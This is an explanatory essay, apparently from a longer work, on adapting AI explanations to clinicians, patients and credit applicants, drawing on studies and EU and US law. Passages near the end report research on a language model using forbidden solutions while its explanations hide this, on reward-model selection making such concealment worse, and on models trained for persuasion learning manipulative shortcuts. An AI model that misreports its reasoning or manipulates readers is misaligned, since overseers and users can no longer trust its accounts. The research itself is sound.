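| Dermatologists' list | 61.8% | 36.2% | 26% |

The model nearly tripled the share of correct names. It also made people more willing to guess, so they gave more wrong names. With the dermatologists' list, people gave fewer wrong names than they did with web searches.

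People's choices about what to do next hardly improved. They chose an appropriate next step in 60.1% of cases with web search and 63.0% with the dermatologists' list, while the model's predictions produced no significant gain. People with the model were also slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% of cases, against 27% with web search).

A more accurate model would therefore not solve the problem by itself. Sayres and Liu think the information was too general, because dermatologists wrote it for each condition without accounting for how severe a particular case was. The researchers also deliberately avoided telling people what to do. Someone with an infected patch of eczema could identify it correctly, read general advice about eczema, and stay at home when they should see a doctor.

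People in the trial judged photographs of strangers, so they might act differently on their own symptoms. Lutton (2026) points out in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* that the trial did not account for skin tone. The trial compared whole tools, so it doesn't show which part of the display helped. The textbook photographs let people check a prediction against what they saw, but did not show why the model had made it.

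### Passing an explanation from one person to another

Joyce would normally get her result from her GP, who would also write to a hospital specialist. *AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026) argues that most designers overlook such handovers because they write explanations for one group at a time. People who receive an explanation later have different knowledge, authority and interests, and its meaning can change as it is passed on. A "boundary object" is something that different groups can use for their own purposes while they all still refer to the same thing.

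For example, the GP might soften the news by saying the test is "just to be on the safe side". Joyce could then mistake it for a routine check and miss the appointment. If the referral letter gave only the 31.9%, the specialist would not know how much that figure depended on her trouble swallowing, and would have no reason to recalculate it if that symptom turned out to be a misunderstanding.

The paper recommends that the people involved agree on a shared vocabulary, revise the explanations together, and keep reviewing them once the system is in use. It also proposes measuring whether everyone interprets an explanation in the same way, how much work it takes to translate, and whether people can contest it. These proposals are based on a case study of diagnostic communication and still need testing. One easy test would be to ask Joyce after the appointment what the result means and what she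 will do next, then compare her answers with the GP's.

A second study that Sayres and Liu describe shows how patients and clinicians might share an explanation. 110 people used a skin app in their own language for a problem they actually had, then saw a clinician straight away. They could open the app during the consultation, and the clinicians used it as a common point of reference. The clinicians reported that it was helpful 92% of the time, though this doesn't show that patients left with a more accurate understanding.

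A company that refuses a customer credit may be unable to explain the score it used if it bought that score from another firm.

### The European ruling on automated credit decisions

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing this decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

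Under the CJEU's ruling in case C-203/22, summarised in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone does not meet this requirement, because it is not concise or intelligible enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

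A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness, so a merely plausible reason would not meet the court's standard. The customer cannot tell the difference, but a regulator with access to the system could test the explanation by changing the data it mentions.

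This right applies now, but only to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. It usually does not cover a decision by a doctor who has consulted a model. It can cover a score bought from another firm, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the buyer relies heavily on it.

### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

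The EU's AI Act has separate duties for each audience. The most relevant ones here concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions about public benefits, and Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives credit scoring as an example of an Annex III use and medical devices as an example of an Annex I product.

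The European Commission publishes the current text of *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, which require roughly the following:

| Article | Who receives the information or support | What they should get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system (the "deployer") | Instructions covering its purpose, accuracy and known risks, and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output | December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) |
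| 14 | The staff who oversee it | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Same dates |
| 86 | The person affected | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |

Article 14 also says that staff should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. Awareness may not be enough, since the pilots who overlooked the traffic around Hanover had been told that their software ignored it.

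Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to systems listed in Annex III from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, neither is yet binding.

The legal status of Article 86 is less clear. The new regulation did not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, was among the provisions postponed. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, while a rejected applicant could reply that the legislators left Article 86 in place on purpose. The text allows either reading. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had prepared a manual telling consumers that they could use the right from August 2026.

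The Act will also exempt high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86, so a lender that keeps its existing credit model unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities, such as one that assesses benefit claims, must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

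Article 86 will also do little for most patients, because it does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I. It applies to credit decisions only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR often does. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues on similar grounds that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. Its main advantage is that it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, including many where a person has the final say.

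One transparency duty did take effect on schedule, in August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must now make sure people know they are dealing with AI. People who are told this still don't learn the reasons for any decision the system influenced.

### Credit refusals and medical software in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender cannot use as an excuse that its model is too complex to explain.

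The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the reasons behind a credit score, both of which resemble feature attribution. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason an applicant is given, even when the model and the application are the same. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. People who only just passed average 26 and 15, so compared with them, the applicant's main reason would be income (a shortfall of 6 points against 5). All applicants average 24 and 19, so compared with that group, the main reason would be length of residence (a shortfall of 9 points against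 4).

These notices also give less information than the European court expects. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant can check a short list for errors, but will not learn how much longer they would need to stay at the same address.

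US law treats medical software for professionals differently from software for patients. Some software that advises professionals falls outside the rules for medical devices if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify. A tool like QCancer might therefore fall outside device regulation if it showed a GP its reasons, but a version for Joyce would need some other exemption.

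For software that does count as a device, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary principles in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). The regulators ask manufacturers to consider patients as well as clinicians, and to communicate a device's purpose, performance and limitations. They also ask for the device's logic "when available", so the manufacturer of an opaque model can easily leave the reasons out.

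## How a system chooses an explanation for each user

The simplest way to give a GP and a patient different explanations is to write one for each role and show the one that matches the person's login. Designers can also let people ask for more detail, filter an explanation by what a person considers relevant, or train software to predict which kind of help will lead that person to the right decision. A closer fit to the individual requires more data about them and is harder to check.

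### Fixed versions and detail on request

Fixed versions are easy to audit because there are only a few of them. Dhar and colleagues suggest basing them on what each group knows and wants. Doctors, for example, know a lot about medicine and little about machine learning, and want help with a decision. But people in the same role can have different needs, as the Italian doctors in the COVID-19 study did.

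Providing detail on request helps only the users who ask for it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often people ask. Their software sometimes hid its recommendation and explanation behind a button. People high in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, clicked the button 52% of the time, while people low in it clicked 21% of the time and so often got no help.

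Users can also make more specific requests than "tell me more". *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents displays for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one, a doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug under that plan, and how often doctors chose the plan for similar patients.

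The researchers call each of these pieces of information a reasoning cue. They designed eight, including unusual features of the case and a recommended plan, then studied six intensive-care teams at work and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding on complex cases. Some cues helped physicians resolve contradictions, and others made them consider alternatives. Physicians valued a cue when it fitted the decision at hand and added to what they already knew, so a display that suits a doctor at the start of treatment may be useless to the same doctor later. The study examined how physicians reasoned, and sepsis treatment often has no agreed right answer against which to score their decisions.

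### Filtering an explanation by what people find relevant

People rarely list every cause when they explain something. Dozens of events may lead to a fatal car crash, but most people mention the drunk driver. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. LIME identified the ten words that influenced the model most, and the display highlighted them.

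Participants first marked relevant words in ten sample reviews. A small classifier learned from these marks to predict which words in new reviews a person would consider relevant, and the display greyed out the rest. The film-review model itself did not change, so greyed-out words such as "this" and "movie" had still influenced its output.

In the first experiment, with 118 people, those who gave marks each got a filter trained on their own marks. The filters did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce overreliance, and people found the whole task more demanding. People who reviewed the model's highlighted words approved 52 different words on average, while those who had to pick words themselves named only 11, mostly positive ones. The filters trained on these self-picked words sometimes greyed out useful words such as "best".

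The second experiment, with 161 people, used one shared filter based on the majority view of earlier participants. The table gives the results for randomly chosen reviews. The model was wrong on half of them, so the middle row can be calculated from the other two.

| | Ordinary highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed right advice | 93.6% | 95.1% |
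| Followed wrong advice | 44.4% | 31.5% |

This is one of the few explanation displays that reduced overreliance without making people reject good advice, probably because, when the model was wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words supporting the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

The benefit would be smaller in normal use, because the model was right on 85.2% of ordinary test reviews. If people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, their accuracy would rise from 88.0% to 91.2%, a gain of about 3 points instead of 7. The shared filter also brought no improvement on the fixed set of 20 reviews used in the first experiment. The only filter that improved decisions was the same for everyone, so the results support removing irrelevant words more than they support personalisation.

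In medicine, such a filter could hide the most important warning. If dermatologists mark rulers as irrelevant, the display will grey out the ruler even in a photograph where the model relied on it. For debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest the opposite rule, emphasising features the user would find abnormal. For rejected loan applicants, they suggest emphasising features the applicant can change.

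### Learning which support to give

Software can also learn from people's past decisions which kind of support helps them. The goal can be written as

a* = argmaxₐ { E[quality | x, h, a] − c · t(a) }

Here x is the case, h is what the software knows about the user, including past decisions, and a is a form of support. The first term is the expected quality of the user's decision with that support, t(a) is the extra time it takes, and c is the penalty for each extra second. The software chooses the form of support with the highest total.

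Suppose a system can offer no support, a prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, which take an extra 0, 5 and 30 seconds. It measures quality as the percentage chance of a correct diagnosis and subtracts 0.1 percentage points for each extra second. All the figures are invented.

| | Nothing | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior dermatologist, chance of being right | 88% | 87% | 89% |
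| Senior, after time cost | **88** | 86.5 | 86 |
| Junior dermatologist, chance of being right | 65% | 74% | 80% |
| Junior, after time cost | 65 | 73.5 | **77** |

The senior dermatologist should get nothing, and the junior should get the explanation. If time mattered three times as much, the junior's totals would be 65, 72.5 and 71, so the prediction alone would be best.

The best choice also depends on how likely the model is to be right about this mole. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and a junior who sees an explanation is right in 90% of cases where the model is right and 40% of cases where it is wrong. That gives the junior's 80% accuracy in the table (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40). If the model has only a 50% chance of being right about a mole, the junior's accuracy with an explanation falls to 65%. This is no better than the junior would do alone, and the explanation takes 30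 seconds.

Estimating these percentages for a real person is the hard part. Modiste, a tool introduced in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), estimates them while the person works. It starts by assuming a 50% error rate for every form of support. After each decision, it records the case, the support and whether the person was right. For a new case, one version finds similar earlier cases and averages the person's errors under each form. It usually picks the form with the fewest expected errors, but sometimes tries one it has little data on. It does not take time into account.

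The researchers tested Modiste with 80 people recruited online. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures, with no help, a model's prediction, or the labels that several other people had given. The researchers had degraded some of the pictures so that the best form of support depended on the animal. In this task, the version of Modiste that uses similar cases led to significantly fewer errors than any fixed form of support. It also did better than a policy that chose support for each case by majority vote among the policies learned for ten other people.

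The other 50 people answered 60 questions on four school and university subjects, with or without answers from an older language model. Modiste did better than giving no help, but no better than always showing the model's answers, because most people benefited from them. Personalisation can improve on a good fixed design only if the best support varies between cases or people.

Each group on the picture task had only five people, and the forms of support were sources of advice rather than kinds of explanation. Modiste also requires feedback after each decision on whether the person was right. A dermatologist may have to wait for a biopsy to get that feedback, and may never get it for a mole that nobody removes.

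### A policy learned from other people's decisions

Buçinca and colleagues first collected data from other people so that their system would not have to learn from scratch for each user. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as someone who wants to become more flexible. The software could give no help, an explanation alone, an explanation with a recommendation, or both on request.

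For the training data, 142 people received these forms of support largely at random. The researchers sorted each decision into one of 64 situations, defined by the person's need for cognition, their initial knowledge, their record on the topic, the topic itself, and whether the AI was right. An algorithm called Q-learning then estimated the value of each form of support in each situation, using the reward

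r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person's answer is right, and d is 1 if they later answer a question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting λ to 0 trains a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 trains a policy for learning.

The researchers tested the policies on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy made better decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI alone. In the second, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

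These gains depend on the policy having information that no real system has, namely whether the AI's recommendation was wrong. When it was wrong, the policy mostly gave no help or hid the advice behind the button. Because there were only two options, software with this information could have recommended the other one and been right every time. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that giving the policy this information is an unrealistic simplification. A real system would have to use the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which shortcuts can make unreliable.

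Helping people learn proved harder than helping them answer correctly. In the first experiment, the learning policy beat the accuracy policy only for people low in need for cognition. In the larger second experiment, there was no significant difference between the two policies.

That experiment also tested explanations without recommendations. People low in need for cognition learned more from these explanations than from a recommendation with an explanation, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, its explanation gave a true but unhelpful fact, so people could learn the fact and still be misled by it. For example, someone who wanted flexibility might read that running is intense exercise.

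### Asking for a judgement first

A system can also choose when to show its advice. Designs that make people think before they accept an answer are called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed data from 199 people who were shown pictures of meals and asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, with the option to revise their answer after seeing the advice, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these three forcing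 designs and covers only the choice of ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think helped them resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly either. The averages imply that on meals where the AI was right, people who were forced to think were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% when people saw the advice immediately, so some of them probably rejected or missed good advice.

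The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people think first but does not show that asking for their own answer works better than making them wait. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong.

Studies of reliance usually record a person's decision before showing the advice. This is itself a forcing function, so these studies may underestimate overreliance in clinics where the advice appears immediately.

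When choosing an explanation, the system has to count the extra thinking time against it. Asking a dermatologist for a diagnosis first is reasonable for a suspicious mole, but doing the same for every alert in a busy intensive care unit would be much harder to justify.

### One attribution, several versions

Once software has chosen what to show, a large language model can word it for each reader. Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, describe a system called XstrAI, which does this for predictions of diabetes and stroke. It keeps the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP scores in a fixed record that is the same for every audience. Three language-model components then work from that record:

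1. The Framer plans the order, tone and cautions for a clinician, a patient or a data scientist.
2. The Narrator writes the text from the plan and the record.
3. The Reviewer checks the text and either accepts it or sends it back, at most twice.

The Reviewer checks for invented facts, SHAP scores reported with the wrong direction or relative size, claims about causes or diagnosis, treatment advice, and language that does not suit the reader. In one stroke case, the text for the patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed toward a negative one. The Reviewer rejected the text and asked the Narrator to separate the reasons for the prediction from those against it.

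Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI with 11 simpler set-ups, using language models as judges and a survey of target readers. XstrAI's texts did best for clinicians and patients, but a single prompt that named the audience did better for data scientists. These comparisons measure preference and suitability for the audience, not the decisions people would make after reading.

Other researchers check faithfulness to the scores more strictly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, compares them with the SHAP table, and returns any errors for correction. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) also checks the arithmetic. If a text gives a baseline of 5%, contributions of 10 and 4 points, and 1 point for everything else, the stated prediction must be 20%. It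 also requires every number in the text to be traceable to the original breakdown.

A text can pass these checks and still leave out something important, so testers also need to measure coverage. One way is to calculate what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, belongs to the features the text mentions. The patient version of Joyce's QCancer result omits only her BMI, which accounts for 2.2 of 112.8 points, so it covers 98%. *NEURON* (2026) reports 94% coverage for its clinical narratives, which also scored higher than raw SHAP output on criteria meant to reflect human needs (0.81 against 0.56).

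*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) adds tests for differences between social groups. A language model may reverse the direction of a score that looks counterintuitive, and may do so more often for some groups than others. It may also mention a characteristic, such as gender, that the predictive model never received. Tone should be checked separately, because two equally faithful texts can differ in how encouraging they sound.

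All these checks compare the text with the attribution. If the attribution misrepresents the model, an accurate rewriting will repeat the mistake for every audience. Testing whether an explanation helps others predict the model's behaviour, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does, checks both the attribution and the rewriting. Testers could ask readers of each of Joyce's two versions what would happen to her predicted risk if she could swallow normally. Both groups should expect a large fall, and the testers can run the model to see whether they are right.

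Sometimes an explanation is the wrong kind, and rewording it cannot help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and argues that no single form suits every task. In fact-checking, for example, highlighting pairs of words can show that a name in the claim matches a name in the evidence, which highlighting single words cannot do. The thesis also proposes methods for producing written explanations that are both readable and faithful to the model's prediction process.

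### Personal style and personal arguments

Rewriting an explanation for an individual can change that person's decisions even when the facts stay the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of its merits or the person's first ranking.

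For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts. For an independently chosen half, it linked its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income, household and age. It gave everyone the same evidence about the companies.

| Personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
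|---|---|---|
| Style | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Arguments | 35.0% | 59.2% |

The effect of style was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Personal arguments had a clear effect, roughly doubling the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. They did not significantly change how likely people said they were to invest in each stock, so the shift in ranking may overstate the change in how people would invest.

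People noticed the personal arguments and felt more influenced by them, but they did not rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. User ratings of the AI would therefore not have revealed the effect.

No ranking was objectively correct, so the experiment measured influence rather than decision quality. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in rotation, so better advice can't explain why people moved towards it. In a hospital, the same technique could make a patient more willing to have an urgent test or to accept a mistaken prediction. Exploratory results suggest that people with less investment experience were easier to sway, which is a concern for patients because they usually know less than the doctor.

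### Changing the model or changing the display

A dermatologist who marks a ruler as irrelevant may mean that the model should not use the ruler or that they do not want to see it. In the first case, engineers can use the mark to retrain the model, as in explanatory interactive learning. In the second, the software changes only the display, as in *Selective Explanations*. If the software handles the first case like the second, the ruler fades from the heatmap but the model still uses it. An interface could avoid this with separate buttons for "wrong reason" and "not useful to me", sending only the "wrong reason" feedback to the engineers.

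General approval is even less informative, because a thumbs-up may mean that an explanation was accurate, easy to read or in agreement with what the user already thought. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer and then guide the training of language models. It found preferences for better-organised answers, but also for more polished language, repetition of the user's own details, and wording more confident than the content justified.

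Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how this can make explanations less faithful. They gave a language model maths problems along with a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use them. The model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the solutions than without them, but the share of its explanations that mentioned using them differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

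The researchers then generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model had access to the text but not to how the language model had reached its answer. It gave high scores to correct answers and lower ones to responses that disclosed breaking the rule, so a correct answer with a misleading explanation scored best.

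Training on the reward model's choices had a similar effect. In seven of eight comparisons, the language model's answers came to depend more on information it had been told not to use, without a matching increase in how much its explanations disclosed this. A reader's preferences would create the same incentive, because a doctor or patient also sees only the text.

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model evidence from outside the explanation. They remove the forbidden information, check whether the answer changes, and pass the result to the reward model. This reduced misleading explanations in their controlled tests. The method works when engineers already know which information to remove, which is easier for a planted solution than for an unknown shortcut in a medical image.

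Telling a model to be honest may not be enough if it is still rewarded only for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for changing a receiver's beliefs learned effective but misaligned shortcuts. Neither guidance in the prompt nor prior training on good examples reliably prevented this while the reward stayed the same. Designers who want explanations to improve decisions should therefore reward correct decisions, including on cases where the model is wrong, and separately test whether the explanations are faithful.

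## What happens when different audiences get the same explanation

Adapting explanations is worth the effort only if different audiences need different explanations. Researchers can check this by giving several groups the same kinds of explanation and comparing their decisions. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

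*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The detailed statistics used here come from the 2025 preprint. Its main figures match those that Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports from the published version.

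### Two tasks and four kinds of support

Everyone judged 12 photographs of skin, half of them of dark skin. The public had an easier task than the physicians and students:

| | Public | Physicians and students |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose between melanoma and a harmless mole | Type up to three possible diagnoses |
| Images the model got right | 10 of 12 | 9.5 of 12 on average |
| Accuracy without the model | 69.7% | 11.5% (physicians, first diagnosis) |
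| Accuracy with the model | 75.8% | 33.0% (physicians, first diagnosis) |

The physicians' task focused on four conditions that doctors diagnose less reliably on dark skin, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. The accuracy figures for physicians cover those four conditions.

Each person received one kind of support throughout: only the model's prediction and confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a short list of reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. Some people made their own judgement before seeing the advice. The others saw the advice first, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

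The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and another model's diagnosis, whether right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis. Its text was therefore a plausible case for the diagnosis, with no information about how the other model had reached it. They also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of and nothing else, which left little room for it to express doubt.

The experiments compare the same kind of explanation across the two audiences, with the wording slightly adapted to each. For the public, the researchers asked for an explanation a lay person could follow, based on the checklist people learn for spotting melanoma. For physicians, they asked for one suited to a doctor with basic knowledge of dermatology.

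### The public followed explanations in both directions

The next table shows how much each kind of support changed the public's accuracy, in percentage points. It covers the people who judged each photograph before seeing the advice.

| Support | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
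| Language-model explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of support that helped people more when the model was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. With each kind of support, people lost between 1.6 and 1.7 points on images the model got wrong for every point they gained on images it got right. This would be expected if the explanations made people follow the model more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

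The evidence for some of these differences is weaker than it appears from the table. Compared with a bare prediction, the language-model explanation did not significantly change people's accuracy when the model was right (p = 0.183) or when it was wrong (p = 0.108). But the gap in accuracy between those two cases was significantly wider with the explanation, by 11.3 points (p = 0.032). So the explanation probably made people's accuracy depend more on whether the model was right, but it is uncertain how much they gained when it was right and lost when it was wrong.

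The quality of the text seemed to have little effect on how persuasive it was. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the model was right, people still gained about 11 points more from poor text than from a poor heatmap, and about 9 points more than from poorly chosen photographs.

In one case Xu and colleagues describe, the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V then wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a standard warning sign. GPT-4V's explanations rarely included invented features. More often they presented an ambiguous feature as evidence, and someone without medical training had no easy way to object.

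Almost all of the public's improvement came from recognising harmless moles. With the model's help, people's accuracy on these moles rose by 11.1 percentage points, which meant fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

The researchers had trained the model to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, and they report that it narrowed the gap in people's accuracy between the two. The gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7 for the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 for the physicians, but direct tests of whether it had changed were not significant for either group.

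### How accurate the model has to be

Showing an explanation instead of a bare prediction gained the public an extra 4.8 points when the model was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost them an extra 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If these effects stay the same whatever the model's accuracy p, the two kinds of support do equally well when

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p)

which gives p = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. Above that the explanation gives better average accuracy, and below it the bare prediction does. The table shows the change in accuracy, compared with no support, for models of different quality.

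| Model is right | Bare prediction | Language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 80% | +4.0 | +6.5 |
| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 |

At the 58% threshold, people do worse with either a bare prediction or an explanation than they would alone. A bare prediction starts to help only when the model is right about 63% of the time, and an explanation when it is right about 61% of the time. Judged by average accuracy, any model good enough to show the public is therefore also good enough to explain. An argument against the explanation would have to be that some mistakes are worse than others.

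That case is fairly strong for melanoma. With a model that is right on 10 images out of 12, the explanation adds about 4 right decisions and about 1.1 wrong ones per 100 images. It does more harm than good if each extra mistake is more than about 3.7 times as bad as each extra right decision is good. Most of the public's gains came from no longer mistaking harmless moles for cancer. The explanation might still be worthwhile if the extra mistakes were false alarms, but if they were missed melanomas, the harm of each seems likely to exceed that threshold. The preprint does not separate the two kinds of mistake.

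The true threshold could be far from 58%, because the 95% confidence interval for the extra gain runs from −2.4 to +12.6 points and the interval for the extra loss is just as wide. The effects may also change with the model's accuracy. Everyone in this experiment used a model that was usually right, and people might learn to ignore one that was wrong half the time.

They might also not learn. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a model that was right 84% of the time narrowed the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers on the new study, tells Zewe that the model hurt people more when it was wrong than it helped them when it was right. She says the public still benefited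 overall because the team had trained a very good model.

### Were the physicians really more resistant?

Physicians' accuracy improved least with the language-model explanation. The table shows the gain in accuracy from each kind of support, first for the physician's leading diagnosis and then for any of the three diagnoses they could enter.

| Support | Leading diagnosis | Any of three |
|---|---|---|
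| Bare prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Zewe's report that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction" holds for the average scores on the leading diagnosis, but heatmaps did better when any of the three diagnoses counted. The prediction alone led the language-model explanation by 8.1 points, but this difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20.7-point lead to a 4.4-point deficit.

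When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by only 0 to 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues call this resilience. In their account, a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

I think the figures are much weaker evidence for this than they look, because the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for psoriasis, then switches to atopic dermatitis because the model predicts it. The physician has followed bad advice, but both diagnoses are wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. Members of the public started at about 70% and had only two options, so they gave up a right answer each time they switched on bad advice. A better measure for physicians would be how often they adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

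The study's measure of deference has the same problem. It counts people as deferential if they were wrong on every image the model got wrong. Physicians saw two or three such images. If these were as hard as the rest, a physician who ignored the model completely would still usually count as deferential, because the chance of getting them all wrong would be 78% with two images and 69% with three.

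This also affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among the public, deferential people started at 65.8% accuracy and the rest at 72.5%. Some of that difference is built into the comparison, because people who are good at the task are more likely to get one of those images right by themselves. The comparison therefore exaggerates the link between lower skill and deference, though lower skill may well make people defer more, as Xu and colleagues argue.

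### What the students add

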